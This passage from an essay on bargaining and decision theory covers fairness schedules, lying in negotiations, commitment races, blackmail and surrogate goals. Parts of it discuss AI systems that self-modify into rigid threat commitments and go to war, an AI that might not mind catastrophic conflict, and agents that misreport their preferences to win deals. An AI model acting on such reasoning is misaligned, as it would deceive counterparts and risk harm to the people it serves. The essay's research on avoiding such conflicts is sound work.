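If Bob exaggerated and called (10, 14) fair, the schedules would meet at (8, 10) instead. With this ratio, for each extra point he claims at Alice's expense, he loses one point and she loses two. He would not gain by asking for less than 12 either, because Alice would accept a deal better for her than her fair point. The policy is unexploitable in the sense that no opponent who foresees it profits by demanding more than the fair point.

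Alice does lose by keeping her own idea of fairness when Bob's view is sincere and fixed, since she gets 10 instead of the 11 she would get by adopting his. Suppose a share *r* of her opponents are like this, and the rest would settle for (12, 12) once they foresaw her schedule. She then averages 12 − 2*r*, compared with 11 if she accepts (11, 13) from everyone, so her schedule is better if fewer than half of her opponents have fixed views.

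The penalty must also account for what the other side can do elsewhere. In Yudkowsky's example, a seller of paperclips responds to an unfairly low price by selling only half as many. This does not hurt a buyer who can go next door, get the same offer, and end up with all the paperclips at the low price.

### Giving each side what the other thinks it is due

In a comment on Yudkowsky's post, Stuart Armstrong proposed a solution that wastes less. Each agent gets the payoff that the other considers fair for it. Bob thinks Alice should get 11 and Alice thinks Bob should get 12, so the result is (11, 12), one point more for each than (10, 11). Bob can't raise his own payoff by claiming more, because his idea of fairness affects only what Alice gets.

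Armstrong's solution is the limit of Yudkowsky's as the penalty shrinks. Let *k* be the number of points the other side must lose for each point that an agent concedes, so that *k* is ½ in the schedules above. If Alice considers (12, 12) fair and Bob claims *c* points more at her expense, the schedules meet where

Alice gets 12 − *c* / (1 − *k*), and Bob gets 12 − *kc* / (1 − *k*).

With *c* = 1, the results are as follows:

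| Penalty *k* | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 10 | 11 |
| 1/10 | 10.89 | 11.89 |
| 1/100 | 10.99 | 11.99 |
| 0 (Armstrong's solution) | 11 | 12 |

Accepting low offers at random, as in the Ultimatum Game, is less efficient. If Alice accepted (11, 13) with 80% probability and otherwise both defected, Bob would still average 12, but she would average only 10.4.

The main objection to Armstrong's solution is that Bob loses nothing by hurting Alice. He gets 12 whether he says that she deserves 11 or 9. One reader of the post imagined "pirates", who choose whatever is best for themselves but break ties by choosing what is worst for others. A pirate in Bob's place would say that Alice deserves as little as possible. Any positive penalty *k* would stop him, because he would lose *k* points for each point she loses. To stop someone who enjoys Alice's losses, *k* would have to be greater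 than the value he places on each point she loses.

If Bob can harm Alice at no loss to himself, he can also easily threaten to do so. For example, he could offer to raise his estimate of what she deserves in return for some concession. Armstrong replied that every system has this weakness. Even if a coin toss decided which of them could dictate the outcome, Bob could promise to be a worse dictator unless Alice made a similar promise to him. Another reader added that an agent known never to give in to blackmail does not need the penalty, which then only increases the losses from honest disagreements. The reader who had raised the pirates partly agreed, saying that the penalty could shrink towards zero between agents who understood each other's algorithms perfectly, and that punishing unfairness would be the "training wheels" of cooperation.

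These replies work against an opponent who wants something from Alice, but not against a pirate, who harms her without asking for anything. It therefore seems sensible to keep at least a small penalty.

Another reason for a penalty is that some opponents may be gullible. Suppose a share *s* of the agents Bob meets would accept (11, 13) outright, while the rest use schedules like Alice's. If Bob claims (11, 13), he gains one point from each gullible agent and loses *k* / (1 − *k*) points with each of the others, so the claim raises his total score if *s* is greater than *k*. If *k* is one-tenth, more than a tenth of the agents must be gullible for the claim to help him, but under Armstrong's solution one gullible agent is enough.

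A larger penalty leaves agents worse off if exaggeration becomes common anyway. If Alice and Bob each claim 13 and allow the other 11, Armstrong's solution gives them (11, 11). With *k* at ½ they get (9, 9), only one point each above the disagreement outcome.

### Lying about preferences

So far, Alice and Bob have disagreed about fairness but have known how much each of them values every outcome. Armstrong's *In the Pareto world liars prosper* proves that agents who have to rely on each other's reports sometimes have an incentive to lie. The proof covers any procedure that takes two players' stated utilities, always selects an outcome on the Pareto boundary (possibly a random mixture of the available options), and treats the players symmetrically when their stated utilities are symmetric. Under any such procedure, there is at least one situation in which a player gains by lying, provided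 that the liar knows the other player's utilities and the available options, and that the procedure treats the lie as true.

The proof uses two situations that look identical once one player has lied. Call the players X and Y, and list X's utility first:

| Stated utilities | True utilities if Y is lying | True utilities if X is lying |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.95, 0.4) | (0.95, 0.95) | (0.6, 0.4) |
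| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| (0.6, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| (0.55, 0.55) | (0.55, 0.55) | (0.55, 0.55) |

If both players were honest, the procedure would have to choose the only symmetric outcome on the boundary. That outcome is (0.95, 0.95) in the situation where Y is tempted to lie and (0.55, 0.55) in the situation where X is tempted.

The procedure uses only the stated utilities, which are the same after either lie, so it must choose the same outcome in both situations. The stated boundary consists of mixtures of (0, 1) with (0.95, 0.4) and mixtures of (0.95, 0.4) with (1, 0). If the chosen mixture includes any chance of (0, 1), a lying Y gets more than 0.95. Otherwise, a lying X gets at least 0.6 instead of 0.55. So one of the two lies must benefit the agent who tells it.

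A procedure can avoid this if it doesn't have to reach the boundary. For example, if a coin toss decides which player chooses the outcome, neither player has a reason to lie. But in the situation where honest players could have had 0.95 each, the coin toss would give them an average of only 0.5 each.

The proof shows only that lying sometimes benefits the liar. *Even with default points, systems remain exploitable* (Armstrong, 2013) shows that the problem is severe for two standard solutions, Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky. A liar who knows everyone's preferences can obtain any available option that both sides prefer to the disagreement outcome, by understating the value of all the other options until they no longer seem worth agreeing to. Fixing the disagreement outcome from outside does not prevent this.

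In the used car example, the buyer could claim that the car was worth only $5,002 to them. The Nash solution would then set a price of $5,001, so the seller would gain $1 and the buyer $2,999. If the seller also lied and claimed to value the car at $7,998, no price would appear to suit both, and they would lose the whole surplus.

Yudkowsky's schedule does not stop such a buyer, because the buyer may agree with the seller that an equal split is fair but misreport how much there is to split. Conversely, Armstrong's theorem does not show that agents with known utilities must leave the boundary when they disagree about fairness.

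Armstrong's *Lying in negotiations* extends the result to any solution that depends only on the disagreement outcome and the two sides' stated utilities, whether or not it reaches the boundary. A liar who knows an honest partner's utilities can get any outcome that the solution would select for some set of preferences the liar could claim. Armstrong suspects that only variants of the coin toss are safe, and they lose most of the gains from trade. The remedies he lists include hiding one's own preferences and discovering the other side's real ones from its history or code. Agents that can read each other are well placed to discover each other's real preferences.

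### Fair sets that must overlap

With two players, the point where their schedules meet is easy to see. *Cooperative Oracles* (Garrabrant, 2017) generalised Yudkowsky's proposal to any number of players and proved that an acceptable deal exists under certain conditions. Garrabrant developed the work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon. They wanted to find an agent that always cooperates with itself and that nobody can exploit on average, even slightly.

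An outcome *p* in this setting is a list of strategies, one for each player. A strategy assigns a probability to each of the player's actions. Player *i*'s fair set contains the outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited, even if the player is exploiting others.

A fair set for player *i* must be defined by a function *f*ᵢ that assigns a set of the player's strategies to each outcome *p*. The fair set consists of exactly those outcomes *p* in which the player's own strategy belongs to *f*ᵢ(*p*). Each *f*ᵢ(*p*) must be nonempty and contain every mixture of its members. The function must also have a closed graph, a form of continuity that rules out certain sudden jumps. In effect, the player must always have some response that protects it from exploitation, whatever the others do.

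These are the conditions of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, and they guarantee that the fair sets overlap:

1. Combine the players' functions into one function *F*, which assigns to each outcome *p* all the outcomes in which every player *i* uses a strategy from *f*ᵢ(*p*).
2. *F* inherits the three properties, so by Kakutani's theorem it has a fixed point, an outcome *p* that belongs to *F*(*p*).
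3. At a fixed point, every player's strategy belongs to *f*ᵢ(*p*), so the outcome is in every player's fair set.
4. The set of fixed points is closed and bounded, so one of them is the best for the first player. If several are equally good, choose the best of those for the second player, and so on. No other fixed point is better for one player without being worse for another.

Garrabrant's procedure selects an outcome that is Pareto optimal in this sense among those every player considers fair. The outcome might not lie on the Pareto boundary of the whole game.

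In one Prisoner's Dilemma, for example, the players cooperate with probabilities *p* and *q*. The first player's utility is 2*q* − *p*, and the second's is 2*p* − *q*. Each player gets 1 from mutual cooperation and 0 from mutual defection. If each feels exploited only when the other gets more, their fair sets overlap where *p* = *q*, and the procedure selects full cooperation.

Now suppose each player thinks that it should cooperate only 90% of the time while the other always cooperates. Each therefore considers 1.1 for itself and 0.8 for the other fair. To discourage the other from holding out for more, each requires that for every unit by which its own utility falls short of 1.1, the other's fall 0.1 below 0.8. For the first player, this means

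2*p* − *q* ≤ 0.8 − 0.1 × (1.1 − (2*q* − *p*)),

which simplifies to *p* ≤ (23 + 40*q*) / 70. The second player's condition is the same with *p* and *q* swapped. The best outcome that satisfies both is *p* = *q* = 23/30, so each player cooperates about 77% of the time and gets about 0.77. Armstrong's solution would give each 0.8. Most of the loss compared with full cooperation therefore comes from the incompatible claims, and only about 0.03 comes from the penalty.

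Making this claim also hurts a player when the other is more reasonable. If the second player insisted only on getting at least as much as the first, each would still get 23/30, whereas the first player would have got 1 by accepting an equal split.

### What remains arbitrary

None of these methods can establish which deal is fair. If Alice and Bob both considered (9, 14) fair, they would agree on it at once, and neither could gain by claiming more. Yudkowsky explicitly assumes that a "magical" solution provides the fair point. Giving both players equal utility would not identify it, because their utilities have no common unit.

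The Nash bargaining solution avoids that difficulty, and one reader proposed it as the natural fair point. It selects (12, 12), where the players' gains over (8, 8) multiply to 4 × 4 = 16, compared with 1 × 6 = 6 at (9, 14). Economists have also tried to justify it through meta-bargaining, in which the parties bargain over which solution to use. Each party names a bargaining solution, and a mechanism turns the two solutions into an outcome. *A non-cooperative approach to meta-bargaining theory* describes mechanisms by Eric van Damme and Youngsub Chun. Under each mechanism, only one solution is an equilibrium choice in every game. Trockel (2002), in *A universal meta bargaining implementation of the Nash solution*, follows van Damme in supporting the Nash solution, using a game in which any number of players may name any solution.

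These results depend on the mechanism, and agents who disagree about fairness may also disagree about which mechanism to use. Naeve-Steinweg (1999) points out that van Damme's mechanism does not always reach the Pareto boundary and proposes a modified version. The Nash solution also depends on the disagreement outcome, so a player who can threaten to make that outcome worse may shift the fair point. Other fair points are designed to ignore threats.

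An agent must also choose how large the penalty is and where its schedule stops. Yudkowsky warns against adjusting the schedule to each opponent in a way that rewards skewed claims, but many schedules avoid this.

Garrabrant's procedure can also allow several outcomes after the players have fixed their fair sets. Suppose the second player is CooperateBot, which considers an outcome fair whenever CooperateBot cooperates, and the first player objects only to getting less than its opponent. Every outcome in which CooperateBot cooperates is then fair to both players and Pareto optimal, whether the first player cooperates always, never or half the time. The procedure picks one of these outcomes arbitrarily.

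## Chicken and the race to commit first

Alice and Bob's schedules of offers work because each agent can learn the other's schedule and respond to it. In the game of Chicken, an agent may gain by refusing to respond. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can go straight or swerve. Your payoff comes first in each pair:

| | Other driver goes straight | Other driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| You go straight | −100, −100 | 5, −1 |
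| You swerve | −1, 5 | 0, 0 |

Each driver does best to swerve if the other goes straight, and to go straight if the other swerves. The game therefore has two Nash equilibria in which exactly one driver swerves, and each driver prefers the one where the other swerves. If a fair coin decided who went straight, each driver would average (5 − 1)/2 = 2. That is better for both than swerving together, so 2 is a natural fair value for the game. If the drivers cannot coordinate, the only equilibrium that treats them alike is for each to go straight with probability 5/104, which gives each an average of about −0.05.

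### Why each driver wants to be unable to swerve

Suppose you are flexible, meaning that you predict what the other driver will do and make the best reply. A driver who knows this can throw their steering wheel out of the window. You then swerve, which gives them 5 and you −1. If they are flexible too, you could have had the 5 by throwing out your own wheel first.

Each driver must therefore first choose between committing to go straight and waiting to see what the other does. If both wait, we assume they toss the coin.

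| | Other driver commits | Other driver waits |
|---|---|---|
| You commit | −100, −100 | 5, −1 |
| You wait | −1, 5 | 2, 2 |

This is another game of Chicken. If the other driver waits with probability *P*, whatever you do, committing is better when

5*P* − 100(1 − *P*) > 2*P* − (1 − *P*),

which means that *P* must exceed 99/102, or about 97%.

*The "Commitment Races" problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) describes how such contests arise between "consequentialists", agents that look only at the expected consequences of their actions and do not care how their options came about. These agents will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they have a reputation to protect. Whichever agent commits first can largely control what the other does.

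"First" here refers to the order in which each agent learns about the other and makes its own choices, not to clock time. A commitment influences only the choices that an agent makes after learning of it. If two agents predict each other without ever meeting, either may work out the other's commitment before settling its own.

Updateless decision theory doesn't settle who commits first either. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* describes updatelessness as one general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to have precommitted to. Under this commitment, the hitchhiker in the desert pays, because the driver's offer depends on the hitchhiker's policy and the driver has no competing policy to impose. In Chicken, it would have been good for each driver to precommit to going straight, provided that the other would have responded by swerving. Each driver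 is supposed to decide from an earlier point of view, but the theory doesn't specify whose is earlier.

A reader of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) argued that neither swerving nor going straight is always the right response to drivers who always go straight. If you swerve, others will become such drivers, but if you go straight, you have become one yourself and the two of you crash. Another reader objected that an updateless agent cannot race to commit first, because calculating its decision only reveals what the decision was always going to be. Soto answered that the agents do not know the result while they are calculating. An agent that thinks the other is simulating it can still decide to stop thinking and be aggressive.

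Since a commitment works only on someone who learns of it, you could also put on a blindfold. The other driver would then gain nothing by throwing out the wheel. But a blindfold is itself a commitment not to respond, and if both drivers wear one, they must rely on their prior beliefs about each other. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence, similarly recommended that an agent commit before it simulates the other side. Its author soon reported a potentially fatal flaw, and now suggests only that the proposal might stop a small overlap between two commitments from escalating into disaster.

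### How well-meant commitments can clash

Commitments can lead to conflict even when they aren't greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to punish bullies. One counts any demand for more than its Nash bargaining share as bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet years later, they discover the difference, but their commitments lock them into war.

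Kokotajlo argues that even an agent able to modify itself may fail to foresee this and choose a better commitment, because the race rewards agents for committing before they have thought enough. They would all benefit if everyone learned more first, but each gains by committing a little earlier than the rest.

People seldom make ruinous commitments, partly because they cannot bind themselves to them. A friend of Kokotajlo's, as a toddler, threatened to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy. A program might be able to bind itself to such a threat by altering its own code, and others could read the code and believe the threat. Kokotajlo also recalls resolving to be updateless when he first heard of the idea, and is now glad that the resolution did not bind him. He argues that the stakes justify more work on preventing disaster, but does not claim that disaster is the most likely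 outcome.

### Swerving 97% of the time

Some proponents of logical decision theory would treat a committed driver like a low offer in the Ultimatum Game. They would swerve with a probability just low enough to make the commitment unprofitable.

If you swerve with probability *p*, a driver who has committed to going straight can expect

5*p* − 100(1 − *p*).

The committed driver's average payoff is at most 2, the fair value, when *p* is no more than 102/105, or about 97.1%. If you swerve 97% of the time, the committed driver averages 1.85 and would have done slightly better by agreeing to toss the coin.

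You average −0.97 − 3 = −3.97 against this driver, which is 2.97 worse than always swerving but 96.03 better than never swerving. Whether the 2.97 loss is worthwhile depends on the share *r* of drivers who would go straight whatever your policy, like the Ultimatum Game machine that nobody designed with Proposers in mind. Suppose the rest foresee your policy. If you always swerve, everyone goes straight and you get −1 each time. If you swerve 97% of the time, the drivers who foresee this toss the coin, and you average −3.97*r* + 2(1 − *r*) across all drivers.

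| Your policy | You get against a committed driver | The committed driver gets | Better than always swerving if *r* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always swerve | −1 | 5 | – |
| Swerve 97% of the time | −3.97 | 1.85 | 50% |
| Never swerve | −100 | −100 | 3% |

A 3% risk of crashing thus deters the same drivers as a certain crash, as long as they foresee it. You can also meet far more drivers who don't foresee it before the losses from crashes outweigh the gains from deterrence.

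As in the Ultimatum Game, only an updateless agent would carry out this policy. Causal and TDT drivers swerve once they see that the other car has no steering wheel. Proponents of the policy add that the other driver gains nothing by committing before you have thought about the matter, because you can respond to a commitment in the same way whenever you learn of it.

### Opponents who expected something else

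Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, disputes that last step. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, he distinguishes strategies that turn out well from strategies that look best given what an agent knows when it chooses. A driver who knows that you swerve 97% of the time has no reason to commit, but may have committed before learning this, while believing that you would probably give way.

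The belief need not be extreme. Suppose a driver thinks there is a probability *g* that you always swerve, and otherwise that you follow the 97% policy. Committing is worth

5*g* + 1.85(1 − *g*),

which exceeds the 2 from a coin toss whenever *g* is above 4.8%. If one driver in twenty always gives way, a driver who cannot tell which kind you are will commit.

You could discourage more of these drivers by swerving less often. If you swerve 95% of the time, a committed driver loses 0.25 on average against you, so *g* would have to exceed 43%. But your average payoff against anyone who commits anyway falls to −5.95. At 90%, *g* would have to exceed 71%, and your average payoff would be −10.9. The best policy therefore depends on what other drivers believe about people like you, and the 97% figure is right only for opponents who know your policy exactly.

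DiGiovanni also asks why the other driver should adapt to you. You do not adapt your policy to theirs because you do not want them to exploit you, and they may reason the same way. Someone who sees that you have committed to refusing high demands can conclude that they should ask for less. But if they commit to a high demand instead, you can conclude that you should stop refusing it.

In the car example, a driver might go straight against everyone, hoping that others will learn to swerve. Against this driver, your 97% policy leaves you 2.97 worse off than giving way would. Going straight leaves the driver only 0.15 worse off than the coin toss would. If each of you is trying to teach the other a lesson, you lose much more by doing so than they do.

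The dispute resurfaced in April 2026 when DiGiovanni published *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which is mainly about limiting the damage once demands clash. A proponent of the 97% policy commented that smart agents using logical decision theories would solve the problem anyway. DiGiovanni replied that the policy shows only that Bob would be irrational to threaten someone he knows will follow it. Bob might have expected a different policy when he committed.

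Both sides accept the arithmetic. The policy still helps against a driver like Bob, because it leads to a crash only 3% of the time, while never swerving always leads to one. But it cannot undo a commitment Bob has already made, and if you have made an equally rigid one, you both crash.

DiGiovanni raises a related problem for the descending schedules of offers. Suppose an AI system called Clippy expects another, called Friendly, to back down without a fight. If Clippy agrees to use schedules, Friendly no longer has to fear a damaging conflict and may demand more. Clippy therefore opts out. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but Clippy would then have to verify what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had opted out.

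### Whether updatelessness helps or hurts

Updateless agents might try to avoid races by doing what a wiser version of their past self would have wanted. DiGiovanni accepts that this could prevent some mistakes. An agent that overlooked an impartial solution when it committed could switch to that solution after discovering it, if its theory allows such revisions. Macé, Clifton and Kollin proposed one such theory, open-minded updatelessness, in 2023.

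Understanding the risks and committing deliberately does not protect the agents. An updateless driver ignores the other driver's commitment when responding to it would weaken its own bargaining position. If both drivers do this, they are back in the original game and must choose using only their prior beliefs. If each is 98% sure that the other will wait, committing appears to be worth 0.98 × 5 − 0.02 × 100 = 2.9, and waiting 1.94. Both commit and get −100, although neither miscalculated.

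Soto traces this to a conflict between learning and bargaining power. A driver who plans to be aggressive only if the other is not can avoid a crash, but lets the other driver decide the outcome. Even thinking about what the other driver might do is a rough simulation of them, and could reveal something that makes the first driver back down. An updateless agent may therefore commit after a few seconds' thought, while its beliefs are still poor.

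The same conflict can arise over mathematical facts. Suppose the predictor in Counterfactual Mugging uses the trillionth digit of pi instead of a coin. Before you know whether the digit is even, you want to be someone who would pay in the losing case. Once you have calculated the digit and let your choice depend on it, you no longer care about the case that turned out to be impossible. But the digit, or the mathematics you learn in finding it, might be useful for something else.

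Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, because it responds to each fact in the way its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but said the difficulty lies in deciding in advance which facts the agent's actions will depend on. Letting them depend on more facts helps the agent adapt to some opponents but lets others exploit it, and no rule strikes the right balance for every set of prior beliefs. The agent also cannot learn everything first and then decide what to ignore, because that decision would depend on everything it had learned.

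A compromise is to ignore observations when choosing a policy but use the results of calculations, so that thinking longer never hurts. One reader who favoured this was willing to give up some gains in cases like the digit of pi. Soto's main worry was that other agents might keep that advantage and exploit those that gave it up.

Soto is also unsure which kind of agent would last longer. An agent that stakes everything on its prior does very well if the prior is right, but may lose disastrously if it is wrong. An agent that always adapts avoids disasters, but may gradually lose its resources to agents that don't adapt.

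A mandatory delay before commitments become binding would let each side withdraw after seeing what the others had chosen. But DiGiovanni's agenda explains in a footnote why agents might not want this protection. Suppose two AI systems each demand 60% of a resource and promise to withdraw if the demands conflict. Either could exploit the other's promise by demanding more and refusing to withdraw. Both may foresee this and prefer to keep their demands unconditional. A delay would therefore have to bind every agent, including those that expect to commit first.

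### Whether capable agents would reason alike

A stronger defence of logical decision theory is that sufficiently capable agents will all see that races to commit first are ruinous. Yudkowsky thinks only foolish agents get into them. He expects smart agents to bargain in a way that gives no one a reason to outmanoeuvre anyone else, and to refuse to reward an opponent who tries anyway.

DiGiovanni doubts that this follows from intelligence. Two agents may accept the same decision theory and still model a negotiation differently, notice different evidence or use different shortcuts. The best way to bargain depends on whom you bargain with, so agents that learned from different populations may use different methods. And an agent may become powerful enough to start a serious conflict before it becomes especially wise.

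Soto adds that greater intelligence makes some tasks easier but not others. Getting better at Go makes it easier for a player to beat a particular human, but not a copy of itself. Soto thinks bargaining is more like playing against a copy, because smarter agents find better ways both to cooperate and to trick each other. He thinks there is a less than 50% chance that most superintelligences could easily coordinate without commitment races.

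A reader of DiGiovanni's essay argued that competition would produce the required convergence, because causal agents that can bind themselves have reason to act like logical agents in future negotiations, and those that don't will end up with fewer resources. DiGiovanni replied that competition rewards agents whom others observe and then treat better, but does not similarly reward making a fair demand that the other side hasn't observed before committing. The reader said that experience might still teach agents that most others accept only roughly fair deals. DiGiovanni agreed that it might, but said an agent might equally expect some others to have committed to high demands, which makes insisting on fairness risky.

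Wei Dai, who introduced updateless decision theory, is also unconvinced that a good solution exists. He has thought about commitment races on and off since 2009, and does not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory, even an informal one. He finds it plausible that the solution is a messy mixture of racing and cooperation, in which everyone tries to make the best commitments as fast as they can. His 2023 post on the subject is titled *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever*. Yudkowsky agrees that there is a structural problem he cannot resolve. He described properties that he thought a solution should have, and did not claim to have derived one.

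Kokotajlo has become fairly optimistic about agents that deserve to be called rational. Most real agents, human or artificial, develop some resistance to exploitation before they learn about commitment races, and aggressive commitments do badly against anyone who resists. An agent could also avoid thinking about what particular rivals might commit to until it has found a good way to bargain. Kokotajlo still considers the problem a priority, because developers might build AI systems on the standard theories, or a system might pick up bad habits early and make them permanent.

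DiGiovanni answered that resistance deters only those who respond to it, and Kokotajlo accepted this. If you never give in, nobody can profit by threatening you, but someone who has already committed to hurting you may do so anyway.

### What each side has to assume

The 97% policy deters commitments only if opponents foresee it, or at least choose by asking how agents like you would respond. It does better than always swerving only if fewer than about half of the drivers you might meet would go straight regardless of your policy.

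The drivers must also have similar ideas of fairness. Suppose the other driver sincerely believes that they should go straight two times in three, which would give them 3 and you 1. To keep them from gaining by this belief, you could accept their terms with a probability just below 102/103 and otherwise go straight into a crash. You would then average about 0.02, so even a modest disagreement about fairness can make you lose almost everything you had to gain.

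DiGiovanni's argument requires that some agents can commit credibly before they learn each other's commitments, and that they are confident enough to do so. With these payoffs, a driver must be about 97% sure that the other will wait. That is a strict condition, and DiGiovanni does not expect aggressive demands to be the norm, since fair ones are compatible with more opponents. But less confidence is needed when conflict is less harmful. If each driver lost 10 in a crash instead of 100, 75% would be enough. An AI system with unusual values might not mind a conflict that humans would consider catastrophic.

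The critics' argument also works only if the agents' decisions are nearly independent. Suppose that with probability *c* the other driver reasons exactly as you do and so makes the same choice, and otherwise waits. For a logical agent, committing is worth 5(1 − *c*) − 100*c* and waiting is worth 2, so committing is better only if *c* is below 3/105, or about 2.9%. A small chance of meeting someone who reasons the same way is therefore enough to keep a logical driver from committing, although a causal driver would ignore it. But as DiGiovanni points out, an agent that is confident the other side will yield has a reason to make its own reasoning as different as possible.

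## Threats, and ways to make a failed bargain less costly

A driver who commits to going straight threatens a crash that would hurt both drivers. Blackmail can work the same way. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who holds a secret that would cost her and her target $1,000,000 each if it came out. She has written a program that she cannot stop once it is running, and that will publish the secret unless the target sends her $1,000 within 24 hours. She predicts the target perfectly and starts the program only if she expects the target to pay.

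A causal agent who receives the blackmail letter pays, because the program is already running and $1,000 is less than $1,000,000. An evidential agent pays for the same reason. The blackmailer foresees this and blackmails both. Either agent would have paid beforehand for a way to bind itself to refuse.

An FDT agent compares a policy of paying, which costs $1,000, with a policy of refusing, under which the blackmailer never sends the letter. It chooses to refuse.

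If the blackmailer mistakes a refuser for a payer 0.09% of the time, a policy of refusing costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, which is less than the $1,000 cost of paying. The FDT agent therefore refuses even after receiving the letter, when refusing is certain to cost it $1,000,000. If she makes this mistake more than 0.1% of the time, the agent pays.

### The agent who has already received the letter

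In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz calls this kind of advice insane. He imagines someone who can escape ruin by making a single $1 payment to a blackmailer. The blackmailer is extremely reliable but not infallible, and the victim will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing cannot deter anyone. FDT recommends refusing because people who refuse seldom receive such letters. Schwarz considers this irrelevant, because the victim can no longer choose not to be blackmailed.

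One reader replied that an FDT agent would pay if the demand were small enough. With $1,000,000 at stake, it would refuse to pay $1 only if the blackmailer wrongly threatened fewer than one refuser in a million. Schwarz answered that a blackmailer could be that reliable, and that refusing, as FDT recommends, would still be wrong. His case is extreme, but the two sides still disagree in principle.

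Another reader passed on a reply from Less Wrong that resembles Neal's argument about simulations. It says that the person reading the letter might exist only in the blackmailer's imagination, in which case refusing would ensure that the real target never receives a letter. Schwarz responded that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

Schwarz accepts that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average than purely selfish causal agents. He thinks a better test is how well a theory does in each decision problem, however the agent came to face it. By that test, the causal agent does better once the letter has arrived. He admits that he cannot prove his test is right, and that neither side can win the argument from neutral premises.

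He also suggests deterring blackmail by changing what the agent wants. A causal agent with enough pride would rather be ruined along with the blackmailer than pay, so blackmailers who knew this would leave it alone too. In the example above, defying the blackmailer would have to be worth more than $999,000 to the agent. One reader objected that this confuses an agent's goals with its strategies. The proud agent would also refuse a blackmailer who threatened everyone regardless of their policy, whereas an FDT agent would pay because refusing would deter nobody.

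### Telling a threat from a hard offer

An agent that refuses threats has to recognise them. A seller who won't accept less than $6,500 for a car puts pressure on the buyer, but the buyer keeps the money if they fail to agree. A blackmailer who carries out a threat leaves the target worse off than if they had never dealt with each other.

*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) adds a second criterion, which is that the threatener announces a harmful act they would otherwise have no interest in carrying out. For example, Alice tells Bob that she will spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless he leaves the local market.

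Suppose the advertisements would bring Alice $150 of new business. She would run them whatever Bob's policy was, so a policy of refusing to pay would not prevent them, and it may be sensible for him to pay her to stop. If they would bring her only $20, she would lose $80 by running them and would do it only to influence Bob. She then has no reason to threaten him if she predicts that he will refuse. Bob may not know how much the advertisements would earn, and Alice has an incentive to exaggerate the amount.

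### Fair points that reward threats

Threats can also affect what counts as a fair deal. The CoCo value, short for "cooperative-competitive", is a solution that Adam Kalai and Ehud Kalai introduced for games in which two players can pay each other. If an outcome gives the players *a* and *b*, each payoff can be written as a shared part and a contested part:

*a* = (*a* + *b*)/2 + (*a* − *b*)/2

*b* = (*a* + *b*)/2 − (*a* − *b*)/2

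The players agree to make the shared part as large as possible. The contested part is a game in which one player's gain is the other's loss, and it has a definite value if both play as well as they can. The CoCo value gives the first player the largest possible shared part plus the value of the contested part, and the second player the same shared part minus that value.

Suppose Alice and Bob can earn $5 each by working together, and otherwise earn nothing. Neither has an advantage in the contest, so each gets $5. Now suppose Alice could instead press a button that costs her $1 and Bob $9. Pressing it wins her (−1 + 9)/2 = $4 in the contest, so the CoCo value gives her $9 and Bob $1. In effect, Bob pays her $4 not to press a button that she would otherwise have no reason to press. If people accept the CoCo value as fair, they have a reason to acquire such buttons.

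In 2022, a researcher who writes as Diffractor proposed the ROSE value, a fair point intended to resist threats. In this game, a symmetrical rule that gives threats no weight would leave Alice and Bob with $5 each, because Alice would press the button only if she hoped to influence Bob.

But such a rule cannot ignore every harmful act. If pressing the button earned Alice $1 instead of costing her $1, she would press it whenever they failed to agree, and Bob would lose $9. A deal would then make them $18 better off in total than disagreement. Splitting that gain equally gives Alice $10 and Bob nothing, the same as the CoCo value. Alice's fair share therefore depends heavily on whether she would press the button anyway.

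### Surrogate goals

A policy of refusing threats does not help against someone who makes a threat by mistake, or who commits to one before learning of the policy. A surrogate goal is meant to limit the harm in these cases. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post. Yudkowsky independently considered something similar.

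Suppose Bob has an AI agent negotiate for him, and he makes it mind Alice burning $100 of her own money exactly as much as it minds her spending $100 on advertisements against him. Alice can threaten to burn the money instead. This threat costs her the same to carry out, and Bob's agent is just as likely to give in to it. But if the agent refuses and Alice burns the money, Bob's business is unharmed.

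Alice must be able to tell that the agent really has this goal. Even then, both threats are equally good for her, so she might still make the original one. Bob could give her a reason to switch by making his agent a little less likely to give in to the original threat. But if Alice overlooked the surrogate goal, the agent would respond to her threat differently from how Bob would want.

A surrogate goal, unlike a policy of refusal, does not reduce Alice's chance of getting what she wants, so she has little reason to oppose it. Bob also does not have to judge how likely she is to threaten him, which he would have to do if he offered her a fixed sum to leave him alone.

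### The Demand Game

Surrogate goals are one kind of safe Pareto improvement. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, explain the general idea with two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, that both want a desert containing oil. Each country appoints a commission of experts to decide whether to demand the desert and whether to raise an army. Aliceland's payoff comes first:

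| | Bobbesia demands, with army | Bobbesia refrains, with army | Bobbesia demands, no army | Bobbesia refrains, no army |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aliceland demands, with army | −3, −3 | 2, 0 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Aliceland refrains, with army | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 5, −5 | 5, −5 |
| Aliceland demands, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| Aliceland refrains, no army | −5, 5 | −5, 5 | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country does better with an army whatever the other does, so both commissions will raise one. If both then demand the desert, the countries fight a war and get −3 each.

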